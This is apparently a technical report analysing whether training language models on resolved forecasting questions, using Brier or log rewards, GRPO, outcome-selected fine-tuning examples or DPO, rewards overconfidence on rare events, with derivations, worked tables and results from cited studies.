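# Fine-tuning language models on resolved forecasting questions: does it reward overconfidence on rare events?

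## How language models are trained on questions that have already resolved

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to events that nobody can simply extrapolate from past data, such as whether two governments will sign a treaty by March. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes its most common form as answering a yes-or-no question whose answer is still unknown but will later be certain. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer such questions from a prompt alone. In recent years developers have also fine-tuned them for the task, which means further adjusting a finished model's internal weights using a narrower set of examples. These examples are resolved questions, whose answers are available to the trainer but not to the model. The model outputs a probability, a formula scores it against the outcome, and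 the training algorithm makes better-scoring answers more likely.

Training on resolved questions could reward overconfidence about unlikely events. Most of these events never happen, so on most questions a forecast of 0.1 percent will score slightly better than a forecast of 1 percent, even when 1 percent is right. Training favors the correct forecast only if the 0.1 percent forecast loses enough on the occasional question that resolves yes to outweigh these small gains.

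AI forecasters are now good enough for people to rely on their numbers. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, a regularly renewed test on questions about the future, still found expert humans clearly ahead of the best language model. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable on that test from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, though, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems kept improving while the human baseline stood still. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the matter.)

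The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids that problem by running people and bots on the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that a team of ten professionals had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outranked every individual bot. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, counted AI agents in five of the top ten places of the summer Metaculus Cup in August (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). However, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested reliably beat the market price it had been given. The leading systems seem roughly as good as the best humans on ordinary questions, but many of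 them combine several models with elaborate news searches, so their standing is only partly evidence about fine-tuning.

### One question, from prediction date to reward

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample question on whether representatives of Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire agreement before 1 March 2026. The prediction date is 3 December 2025. The resolution criteria require a written agreement, confirmed by official sources or major news outlets, and exclude informal understandings and one-sided pauses in the fighting.

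The model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, receives this text with ten summaries of news articles, the latest dated 2 December. In one, an American official says Ukraine has agreed to a deal with only "minor details" outstanding, while in another the Kremlin's spokesman rules out major concessions. The model's instructions are to take established facts in the articles as true, to treat experts' predictions as evidence to weigh, and to finish with a number between 0 and 1. It writes out some reasoning before giving the number.

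To keep later information from the model, trainers leave out every article published after the prediction date and choose events that resolve after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its original training text ends. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call the corresponding failures feature leakage, where later information enters the input, and parametric leakage, where the model's weights already contain the answer. Both precautions can fail. Karger and colleagues point out that published cutoffs are often estimates, and that later rounds of training can add newer knowledge. A leak would particularly harm calibration, because a model that has partly memorized the outcome would be rewarded for certainty that the evidence available at the prediction date does not support.

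*Future-as-Label*, an earlier paper from the same group (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), uses a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to determine each question's outcome. This model reads news from after the prediction date and never sees the forecasts. The researchers discard questions that it cannot resolve with high confidence, and the rest are labeled 1 for yes or 0 for no. The paper treats labeling mistakes as noise, which is reasonable for a question near 50 percent. For events that happen once in a hundred times, a false-yes rate of even half a percent would badly distort the apparent frequency.

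A scoring formula computes a reward from the forecast and the label, and the algorithm uses that reward to adjust the model's weights. In the scoring-rule study, the training set had 7,076 questions, 27 percent of which resolved yes. Training ran for 200 steps with a batch size of 32, so the model was trained on at most 6,400 of the 7,076 questions.

In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, the forecasting company Mantic reports training the same GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" Mantic's research agents first gather evidence for each question. The model then gives a probability distribution over when the event will happen, and software uses it to calculate the probability that the event happens before the deadline. On Metaculus questions from 2025, training raised the model's score from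 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made searching for evidence part of the training, so the reward also shapes what the model looks up. Forecasting each event on several dates turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks, though there were still 1,028 separate outcomes.

### The Brier score and the log score

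Write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome label. The two common scores are:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

A lower Brier score is better, so trainers use its negative as the reward. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. A forecast of 5 percent gets a Brier score of 0.0025 and a log score of −0.05 if the event does not occur, and a Brier score of 0.9025 and a log score of −3.0 if it does. A forecast of 50 percent always gets a Brier score of 0.25, the usual benchmark for an uninformed forecast. The Brier score can never exceed 1, but the log score has no lower limit, so both papers by Turtel's group restrict probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999.

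Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. They are strictly proper, because every other report does worse. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Let q be the true probability that y = 1:

Expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the forecast, so the expected score is lowest exactly when p = q. Any other forecast raises the expected score by (p − q)², which is very small when p and q are both close to zero. For the log score, the derivative of the expected value is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q.

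The ceasefire was either going to happen or not, so "true probability" here means the probability supported by the information available on the forecast date. Ye and colleagues distinguish three probabilities: the one supported by the whole archive up to that date, the one supported by what the model found, and the one the model reports. A forecast can therefore be poor because the search missed something or because the model misjudged the evidence it found.

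### Calibration, and overconfidence on rare events

A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70 percent of the events to which it gives a 70 percent chance should occur. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so a single outcome is little evidence of it either way. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI did solve one. That outcome alone doesn't show poor calibration, because about one in twenty events given a 5 percent chance should happen. Alexander's criticism of the forecasters is stronger because he counts this forecast among a run that underestimated AI progress.

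Calibration alone is also not enough to make forecasts useful. In the scoring-rule study, 28.5 percent of the 965 test questions resolved yes, so a forecaster who answered 28.5 percent to all of them would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in telling one question from another. That forecaster's Brier score would have been 0.204, compared with 0.165 for the best trained model (lower is better).

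The usual summary measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts forecasts into bins, often ten, and finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues report that training cut ECE on 293 Metaculus questions from 0.218 to 0.104. This is a large overall gain in calibration, but it does not show how the model did on the least likely events.

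In this report, a rare event is one with a true probability below about 5 percent. A model is overconfident on rare events when it gives them probabilities lower than the rate at which they happen. The standard example here is a model that gives a probability of 0.1 percent to events whose true probability is 1 percent. Its forecasts imply that one in 1,000 such events will happen, but about ten do. Someone who uses these forecasts to price insurance or prepare for a disaster will underestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

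Extreme forecasts are often correct. If a head of government has shown no sign of leaving, 0.1 percent may be a sensible chance of a resignation before midnight, and 3 percent would be too high. So a model that gives more low probabilities after training has not necessarily become overconfident. That depends on how often events of that kind occur. Turtel and colleagues found that their trained models gave many more low probabilities than the original model, and that the trained models' forecasts generally matched observed frequencies better.

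### Three ways to train on outcomes

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model to make supplied answers more likely. For forecasting, someone must first choose which answers the model should imitate. For an early system, Danny Halawi and colleagues (2024) had a model produce several answers to each question and used the outcomes to pick high-scoring ones as examples. The outcomes thus affect training through the choice of examples, and the model learns to imitate both the reasoning and the probability in each one.

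In preference training, the trainer marks one of two answers as better, and the algorithm makes that answer more likely relative to the other. With resolved questions, the better answer can be the one whose probability was closer to the outcome. The basic form of the method records only which answer was better, not how much better it was. If the event did not happen, a forecast of 2 percent therefore gets the same label when paired with a forecast of 5 percent as when paired with one of 60 percent.

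Reinforcement learning uses the size of the score. The model samples several answers to the same question, and each answer, including its reasoning and final probability, is called a rollout. Mantic and the scoring-rule study used eight rollouts per question, and *Future-as-Label* used four. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. The algorithm makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. This is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind most of the work discussed here. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) identifies this step as a cause of overconfidence, and several forecasting teams leave it out.

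Suppose four rollouts on the ceasefire question produce forecasts of 2, 5, 10 and 20 percent, and the reward is the negative Brier score. The advantages are then as follows.

| Stated probability | Advantage if the answer is no | Advantage if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.013 | −0.132 |
| 5% | +0.011 | −0.074 |
| 10% | +0.003 | +0.018 |
| 20% | −0.027 | +0.188 |

The algorithm reinforces the lowest forecast most after a no and the highest most after a yes. If the true probability was 5 percent, the 5 percent rollout does not get the largest advantage from either result alone, but it does on average. Weighting the no and yes columns 95 to 5 gives it an expected advantage of +0.0065, the largest of the four, compared with +0.0056 for the 2 percent rollout.

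### What a proper score leaves open

The proof of properness concerns that average, which no training run computes. The ceasefire question has one outcome, so the model receives the score from only one of the two columns. The correction has to come from other questions, some of which resolved yes, that are similar enough for the model to generalize from them. Few questions about rare events resolve yes. A set of 300 questions about 1 percent events should contain about three that did, but could easily contain one or five.

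The updates are also imperfect because they rely on a handful of rollouts per question and stop after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the model has reached the best report. Turtel and colleagues trained the same model on the same questions under five different scores, and the resulting forecasters differed in calibration. Some of the difference may be luck, since they ran most of the conditions only once. All five scores are strictly proper, so in theory they have the same best report, but the models did not reach it in 200 steps of training.

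## What a 1 percent event earns in training

Two proper scores can agree on the best report and still differ widely in what a wrong report costs. The expected cost is the regret: the expected score for reporting the true probability, minus the expected score for what the forecaster actually reported. For the Brier score it is the (p − q)² from the proof of properness, with q for the true probability and p for the stated one. For the log score, as *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) notes, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

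Log regret = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Ye and colleagues sum the squared error over every possible answer, not just "yes." This doubles the Brier scores for a yes-or-no question but doesn't change the comparisons below.

### Saying 0.1 percent when the truth is 1 percent

The evidence may support a probability of 1 percent on a question such as whether a secure head of government will resign within the month. If the answer is no, a forecast of 1 percent gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1 percent gets 0.000001, so the lower forecast does better by 0.000099. If the answer is yes, the scores are 0.9801 and 0.9980, and the lower forecast does worse by 0.0179. The table shows how much reward a model gains or loses by forecasting 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

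| Reward | If the answer is no | If the answer is yes | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative Brier score | +0.000099 | −0.0179 | −0.000081 |
| Log score | +0.0090 | −2.30 | −0.0141 |

The average weights the "no" column at 99 percent and the "yes" column at 1 percent. Over 100 such questions with one yes, the lower forecast gains a total of 0.0098 in Brier score on the 99 nos and loses 0.0179 on the yes. A single yes cancels the gains from about 181 nos under the Brier score and about 254 under the log score. A 1 percent event averages only 99 nos for each yes, so the lower forecast scores worse on average under both.

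Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe the same asymmetry in their own training in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. Overconfident forecasts earn modest gains when they are right and large penalties on the rare occasions when they are wrong. They treat those penalties as the signal from which a model learns calibration.

### The same kind of error near 50 percent

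If the true probability is 50 percent and the model predicts 40 percent, the Brier regret is 0.01 and the log regret is 0.0204. Understating a 1 percent risk tenfold, to 0.1 percent, produces a Brier regret about 123 times smaller than that, but a log regret only about a third smaller.

The Brier score depends on the distance between the two probabilities, which is 0.9 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second. The log score is sensitive to their ratio. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a true probability of 0.1 percent, comparable to the estimated chance of a magnitude 5.5 earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the one that struck there. Under the Brier score, a forecast of exactly zero has a better expected score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. In the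 1 percent example, a forecast of zero would therefore have a better expected score than a forecast of 2.1 percent. Under the log score, a forecast of zero has infinite regret.

Models do sometimes answer zero. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues report that one of theirs gave a probability of 0.000 to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, which they regard as unlikely but not impossible. If the true chance was 1 percent, that answer had a Brier regret of just 0.0001. (The training of that model also divided rewards by their spread, so the Brier score was not the only possible cause.)

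Whether this leniency matters depends on what the forecasts are for. Serafini and colleagues suggest the log score where overconfidence could put lives at risk, as in an alarm system, and consider the Brier score suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also recommends the log score for distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

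The Brier regret is also tiny compared with the improvements trainers look for. In the comparison of five scoring rules by Turtel and colleagues, training with a Brier reward lowered the average Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. Correcting the tenfold error on a set of only 1 percent events would lower the score by 0.000081, about 260 times less. A trainer who watched only the average Brier score would probably not notice whether the model had learned to forecast 1 percent or 0.1 percent.

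### In what sense the training rewards overconfidence

For an event with a 1 percent chance, a forecast of 0.1 percent earns a lower average reward than a forecast of 1 percent under both scores, as it would under any other strictly proper score. In that sense, this training does not reward overconfidence, though the claim that it does can have other meanings.

Training on resolved questions rewards overconfidence about rare events in the sense that, for an event with a 1 percent chance, a forecast of 0.1 percent usually earns a higher reward than a forecast of 1 percent. Every sensible scoring rule gives the lower forecast a higher reward when the event does not happen, which is 99 times in 100. The rarer the event, the more often the overconfident forecast earns the higher reward.

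The statement may instead mean that training barely penalizes the error. That is true with the Brier score but mostly false with the log score, although a trainer who clips probabilities at 0.001 removes any further penalty for going lower.

The objection to the Brier score is that its average reward favors the right answer by so little that other influences on the model, such as luck in the outcomes, can easily outweigh it.

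### A training set in which nothing happens

If n events are independent and each has a true probability of 1 percent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99 to the power n. That is 0.605 for 50 questions, 0.134 for 200 and 0.049 for 300. A trainer with 50 such questions will therefore usually have no example of the event happening.

If none of the events happen, the best constant forecast is zero. A constant forecast of p gets a Brier score of p² and a log score of ln(1 − p) on every question, and both are best at p = 0. If a few events do happen, the best constant forecast is the fraction of questions on which they happened, whatever the true probability was.

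Serafini and colleagues show that when two forecasters each give one fixed probability for every question in a finite sample, their ranking depends only on the share of events that happened. For forecasts of 0.1 and 1 percent, the break-even share is 0.55 percent under the Brier score and 0.39 percent under the log score. Below that share, the overconfident forecast of 0.1 percent gets the better total score. The next table gives the chance of this for training sets of different sizes when the true probability is 1 percent.

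| Independent questions | Expected events | Chance of no events | Chance that 0.1% outscores 1% (Brier) | Chance that 0.1% outscores 1% (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| 200 | 2 | 13.4% | 40.5% | 13.4% |
| 300 | 3 | 4.9% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% | 6.6% | 1.0% |

With 200 questions, a single event is a share of 0.5 percent, which is enough for the 1 percent forecast to win under the log score but not under the Brier score. With 50 questions, the choice of score makes no difference, because one event puts the 1 percent forecast ahead under either. The log score can favor the 1 percent forecast at a lower event rate than the Brier score, but that forecast loses under both if no event occurs.

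Chance can also make a rare event look more common than it is. Among 200 questions about 1 percent risks, there is a 14 percent chance of at least four events, which would make the risk look like 2 percent or more. Across many kinds of question these errors roughly cancel, but not among the lowest forecasts. A model that follows its training outcomes closely will give its lowest probabilities mainly to the kinds of event that did not occur in training. Some of those were nearly impossible, but others were 1 percent risks that were absent by chance. Events the model forecasts at 0.1 percent will therefore happen more often than that, even if its forecasts are right on average.

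These figures assume that the questions are independent, but news questions often are not. Fifty questions about the consequences of one possible war may all depend on whether the war starts. If the war has a 1 percent chance of starting and none of the consequences can happen without it, the chance that none of them happens is at least 99 percent, instead of 60.5 percent.

### Repeated passes over the same questions

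One pass through a small training set may not move the model very far, but further passes move it further in the same direction. When a question first comes up, its outcome has not yet affected the model's weights, and the resulting update is a fair draw from the updates that such questions produce. For a 1 percent event, that means the update for a no 99 times in 100 and the update for a yes once. On the second pass, the outcome is the same as before. Ye and colleagues prove that the reward favors true probabilities, and they state explicitly that the proof averages over a population of questions and does not assume that rerunning a resolved question draws a new outcome.

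Repeating training questions could produce false certainty, as Laplace's rule of succession illustrates. The rule estimates the probability of a yes after adding one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to the record. After 50 nos, it gives 1/52, or 1.9 percent. Ten passes over those 50 questions produce 500 nos, and counting them as separate questions would lower the estimate to 1/502, or 0.2 percent. Fine-tuning does not follow Laplace's rule, but it also treats each repeat as new evidence.

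A yes in the training set only partly protects against overconfidence. With enough repetition, the model can memorize the answer and raise its forecast on that question while leaving its forecasts on similar questions near zero. The model may also have settled on one very low answer before a rare yes appears, leaving no higher answer for GRPO to reinforce. GRPO compares rewards within a group of rollouts, so if all eight say 0.1 percent, they get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and even a yes leads to no correction.

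Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained their reinforcement learning models on each question once, in chronological order. They write that showing a model past questions again "leads to severe over-fitting," because the model in effect learns the future. They give no figures for this claim, which is about forecasts in general and not rare events specifically. Their preference-trained model made four passes through the questions, but it was also trained with a different method, so comparing it with the others would not isolate the effect of repetition.

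Later studies have mostly kept to a single pass. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained for 160 steps on 32 questions at a time, one pass over their 5,120 questions. The scoring-rule comparison stopped before completing a pass. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) made one pass over 2,113 questions from the prediction market Polymarket with a Brier reward. On 265 questions that resolved after all the training questions, expected calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. However, they kept only questions with a market price between 10 and 90 percent, so the result is almost no evidence about 1 percent events.

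The result from Ye and colleagues seems to be an exception. A run of 120 steps with 128 forecasting tasks per step would amount to nearly four passes over their 3,965 tasks. Since each event appears on several dates, the model would train on each outcome about fifteen times. Training still improved the Brier score on later events from 0.731 to 0.626 (on the doubled scale, and mostly for questions with more than two possible answers). A version trained on just one date per event, with the same number of updates per step, reached only 0.668. Repeating an outcome may do less harm when the evidence around it changes. The team also used 80 separate events to choose which saved version of the model to keep, which guards against a general decline but would not detect a Brier regret of 0.000081 per question.

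Research outside forecasting also suggests that the harm from repetition varies. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares many passes over 200 worked examples of long reasoning with a single pass over a larger set. With repetition, the error on the training examples fell almost to zero, while the error on unseen examples rose and the model became more confident. The model was overfitting by the usual measures, yet repetition gave better results on the paper's tasks. This is less reassuring for forecasting, because excess confidence may do no harm when only the correctness of an answer counts, but forecasts are scored on the probability they state.

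### When other questions make up for the missing events

A language model applies what it learns from one kind of question to others. If 50 questions about resignations all resolve no, the model may still learn that apparently stable situations sometimes end from 250 questions about coups, defaults and broken treaties. If those events also have a probability of 1 percent and the model treats all 300 questions as one kind, the chance that it sees no yes in training falls from 60.5 percent to 4.9 percent.

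In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when this sharing breaks down. They trained small language models to predict the next word or word fragment, using the same text repeatedly. Some of the models had an added lookup table that gave each short sequence of text its own learned representation. In those models, every pass over the text raised the probability of continuations that had appeared in training and lowered that of all others. The harm was greatest for rare sequences. A forecasting model that learned resignations in isolation would similarly raise the probability of "no", the only continuation it had seen, and lower that of "yes".

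This mostly did not happen in the models without the table. Over four passes, the ordinary model's average probability for continuations found only in the test text rose from about 1 percent to 6 percent. The researchers also excluded a random 2 percent of sequences from the training signal after the first pass. In the ordinary model, predictions for these sequences kept changing almost as much as the rest, which shows that training on other sequences affected them. With the table, training on the other 98 percent barely helped or harmed predictions for the excluded sequences. The experiment shows that the same repetition can help or harm depending on how much a model shares between cases, though the size of these effects may not carry over from predicting text to forecasting events.

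There is some evidence that what forecasting models learn from one set of questions carries over to others. The model in *Future-as-Label* trained only on machine-generated questions but was better calibrated on Metaculus questions, which people had written, so memorized answers cannot explain the improvement. However, a model could learn to be less extreme in general and still get the rarest events wrong.

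Sharing can also go too far. Suppose half of the 300 questions concern events with a probability of 0.1 percent and the other half concern events with a probability of 1.9 percent. A model that cannot distinguish the two groups will do best by forecasting 1 percent every time. It will be calibrated over the whole set, but it will give the likelier events about half their true probability.

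## Training on the forecasts that came closest to the outcome

Two early methods trained the model to imitate or prefer the forecasts that came closer to the outcome. Reinforcement learning on forecast scores has since largely replaced both. They are still useful to study because choosing forecasts by outcome can reward overconfidence on rare events, even when the trainer uses a proper score to compare them.

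### Imitating forecasts that beat the crowd

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a version of GPT-4 on model-generated forecasts that had beaten the human crowd. The questions came from five forecasting platforms, which publish a combined forecast from all their users. For each question, they generated 16 forecasts, one for each combination of two sets of news articles, four prompts and two models. They kept a forecast only if its Brier score was lower than the crowd's.

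The researchers recognized that this rule could make the model overconfident, so they discarded any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's. In the remaining examples, they replaced the model's forecast with the average of that forecast and the crowd's. Of 73,632 answers, 13,253 qualified. To save money, they trained GPT-4 on only the 6,000 most recent, in two passes.

The finished system combined three forecasts from the fine-tuned model with three from an ordinary GPT-4. On 914 test questions, its average Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.186 for a version without fine-tuning and 0.149 for the crowd. Fine-tuning closed about a fifth of the gap with the crowd.

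### How this selection shifts a 1 percent forecast

Suppose the crowd correctly gives an event a 1 percent chance. If the event doesn't happen, only forecasts below 1 percent are closer to the outcome than the crowd's, and if it does happen, only forecasts above 1 percent are. So about 99 out of 100 such questions can contribute only training examples whose forecasts are too low.

A simple case shows the size of the bias. Let q be the true probability, which is also the crowd's forecast, and let half of the candidate forecasts lie a distance d above it and half the same distance below. The average forecast in the selected examples is then:

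q(q + d) + (1 − q)(q − d) = q − d(1 − 2q)

When an event has a 50 percent probability, the bias is zero because selection favors high and low forecasts equally often. When the probability is 1 percent and the candidate forecasts are 0.5 and 1.5 percent, the average selected forecast is 0.51 percent, about half the true probability.

The 15-point limit does not help here, since no forecast can be more than one point below 1 percent. Averaging with the crowd reduces the error by raising the 0.51 percent to about 0.76 percent. Even a forecast of zero becomes a training target of 0.5 percent, so the examples can understate the crowd's figure by half at most. A tenfold error, from 1 to 0.1 percent, could happen only if the crowd made a similar mistake.

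The direction of the bias also depends on the candidate forecasts. Suppose all 16 lie between 2 and 10 percent and the crowd's forecast is lower. If the event doesn't happen, none of them beats the crowd, and the question adds no training examples. If it does happen, all 16 qualify, even though every one is too high. Training on the selected forecasts would then raise the model's forecasts for rare events.

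This may be closer to what happened. Halawi and colleagues report that their system rarely gave low probabilities, perhaps because safety training had taught the underlying models to hedge. Events that it considered very unlikely happened even less often than it predicted. These measurements cover the whole system, including the ordinary GPT-4, so they do not isolate the effect of selection. But they show that the system's main error on unlikely events was underconfidence.

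### Ranking pairs of forecasts

A year later, in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) trained two small models, Phi-4 and a compact version of DeepSeek-R1, on Polymarket questions without using crowd forecasts. Each model answered each question twice, with a few more attempts if the two probabilities were the same. The researchers dropped questions on which the model kept giving the same probability, which left 9,427 pairs of differing forecasts. In each pair, they ranked the forecast closer to the outcome as the better one. If the answer turned out to be no, for example, a forecast of 4 percent ranked above one of 8 percent.

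They then applied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) developed in *Direct Preference Optimization* for learning from people's choices between two answers. DPO measures how the odds between the two answers change relative to the original model.

On 2,300 later questions, training improved DeepSeek's average Brier score from 0.212 to 0.197, almost level with the much larger GPT-4o at 0.196. A control model trained on randomly ranked pairs stayed at 0.212, so the improvement came from the outcomes and not just from exposure to more news. The next table shows how often each model came very close to the outcome or missed it badly.

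| Model | Brier score below 0.05 | Brier score above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, original | 23.2% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, random rankings | 23.1% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, ranked by outcome | 32.8% | 8.5% |
| Phi-4, original | 21.0% | 7.3% |
| Phi-4, random rankings | 20.4% | 6.4% |
| Phi-4, ranked by outcome | 35.7% | 8.9% |

A score below 0.05 means the forecast was within about 22 percentage points of the outcome, and a score above 0.5 means it missed by more than 70. For DeepSeek, training produced about 220 more close forecasts and 24 more bad misses. The increase in bad misses could be chance, but Phi-4 shows the same pattern more strongly. Training on outcomes seems to have made both models' forecasts more extreme.

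Bolder forecasts are not necessarily overconfident. A calibrated forecaster who finds good evidence and moves from 35 to 25 percent will also have more bad misses, because a yes after a 25 percent forecast gives a Brier score of 0.56. The paper reports no calibration figures that would show whether the bolder forecasts are overconfident. Its two thresholds also cannot distinguish a forecast of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent, since both count as close after a no and as bad misses after a yes.

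### Who was closer, but not by how much

Ranking forecasts by absolute error, squared error or log score produces the same training pairs. If 4 percent is closer to the outcome than 8 percent, it does better on all three measures. Turtel and colleagues say the Brier score restrains overconfidence because squaring the error penalizes large misses especially heavily. That is true of the score itself, but squaring doesn't change which of two forecasts ranks higher.

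A forecast of 0.1 percent gets a slightly better Brier score than a forecast of 1 percent each time a question resolves no, but a single yes cancels the gain from about 181 nos. Ranking the two forecasts by which came closer to the outcome ignores the size of these differences and counts every question equally. If the event has a 1 percent chance of happening, the lower forecast therefore wins 99 comparisons out of 100 on average.

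A forecast of zero would in turn beat 0.1 percent 99 times in 100, so the ranking favors lower forecasts even below the true probability. The same problem affects more common events. If an event has a 30 percent chance, a forecast of zero beats a forecast of 30 percent 70 times in 100. A forecaster wins the most comparisons by answering zero whenever "no" is more likely and 100 percent whenever "yes" is.

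Human forecasting contests have the same problem. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80 percent chance and one who believes it has a 90 percent chance. If both report honestly and only the better scorer gets a prize, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks is 20 percent likely. By reporting 95 percent instead, the first forecaster would win whenever the event happens, and so expects to win 80 percent of the time. The winner of a 2017 basketball-forecasting contest, quoted in the paper, had modeled the other entrants and searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

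They prove that no deterministic rule for picking a winner can always make honesty the strictly better choice. Their solution is a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning depends on the difference in scores. With two entrants and the Brier score, the 0.1 percent forecast would win about 50.005 percent of the time after a no and 49.1 percent after a yes, which works out to slightly less than half the time overall. A trainer could in principle label preference pairs by such a lottery, but the labels would be almost random, so the model would learn very slowly.

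### Deriving the DPO optimum

The strength of the incentive in DPO follows from its loss function. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, Rafailov and colleagues minimize:

−ln σ(β ln[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β ln[π(l)/π₀(l)])

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to it, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Lowering the constant β weakens the pull towards the original model.

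Let A be an answer of 0.1 percent and B an answer of 1 percent, ignoring the reasoning that accompanies them. Let h be the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the odds of A against B:

h = ln[π(A)/π(B)] − ln[π₀(A)/π₀(B)]

Over many questions about 1 percent events, A is the preferred answer 99 percent of the time and B the other 1 percent. The average loss is therefore:

L(h) = −0.99 ln σ(βh) − 0.01 ln σ(−βh)

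This has the form of a log score, with its sign reversed, for the forecast σ(βh) that A will be closer to the outcome. Since the log score is proper, the loss is lowest when σ(βh) = 0.99, which means that βh = ln 99. Converting back from logarithms gives:

π(A)/π(B) = 99^(1/β) × π₀(A)/π₀(B)

The model has correctly learned that A has a 99 percent chance of being closer, but DPO turns this into a preference for giving answer A. With β = 1, the odds of A against B rise 99-fold. Turtel and colleagues used β = 0.1, which makes the factor 99¹⁰, or about 9 × 10¹⁹.

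Training on the scores, with the same pull towards the original model, favours the correct forecast of 1 percent, whereas training on the ranking overwhelmingly favours 0.1 percent. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from an objective equal to the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. At its optimum, the odds of A (0.1 percent) against B (1 percent) change by a factor of e^(Δ/β), where Δ is A's average reward minus B's. The Brier reward has Δ = −0.000081, so with β = 0.1 the factor is 0.9992, a slight move towards 1 percent. With the log score the factor is 0.87, a moderate move in the same direction.

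### When every observed ranking agrees

The factor of 99¹⁰ depends on the model learning from nos and yeses in the right proportion. A small set of similar questions may contain no yeses at all. With 50 independent events that each have a 1 percent chance, this happens 60.5 percent of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that if one answer wins every observed comparison, the DPO optimum gives the losing answer a probability of zero. This is true for any β, so a stronger pull towards the original model does not prevent it.

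Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets a finite target for the change in odds. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that IPO's squared loss penalizes moving the odds between two answers too far from those of the original model. If A and B are the only answers and the original model gives them equally often, IPO with the same constant of 0.1 would multiply the odds of A by about 134. That is far less than 9 × 10¹⁹, but IPO still favors the wrong forecast because it learns from the same rankings.

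### What held the trained models back

These calculations assume that training reaches its optimum. Several features of the two forecasting teams' training probably kept their models far from that optimum, and neither team measured how its model's forecasts changed on events with a known 1 percent chance.

The most important factor is probably that the original models were underconfident. If a model gives 5 percent to a 1 percent event, ranking pushes the forecast down, which improves it until it reaches 1 percent and makes it worse after that. An underconfident model could therefore end up better calibrated if training stops early enough, even though the training signal doesn't indicate when to stop.

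Turtel and colleagues found that accuracy leveled off after four passes for DeepSeek and five for Phi-4. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as one way to limit overfitting in DPO. But average accuracy barely changes when a model's lowest forecasts become too low, so it is a poor measure for deciding when to stop training.

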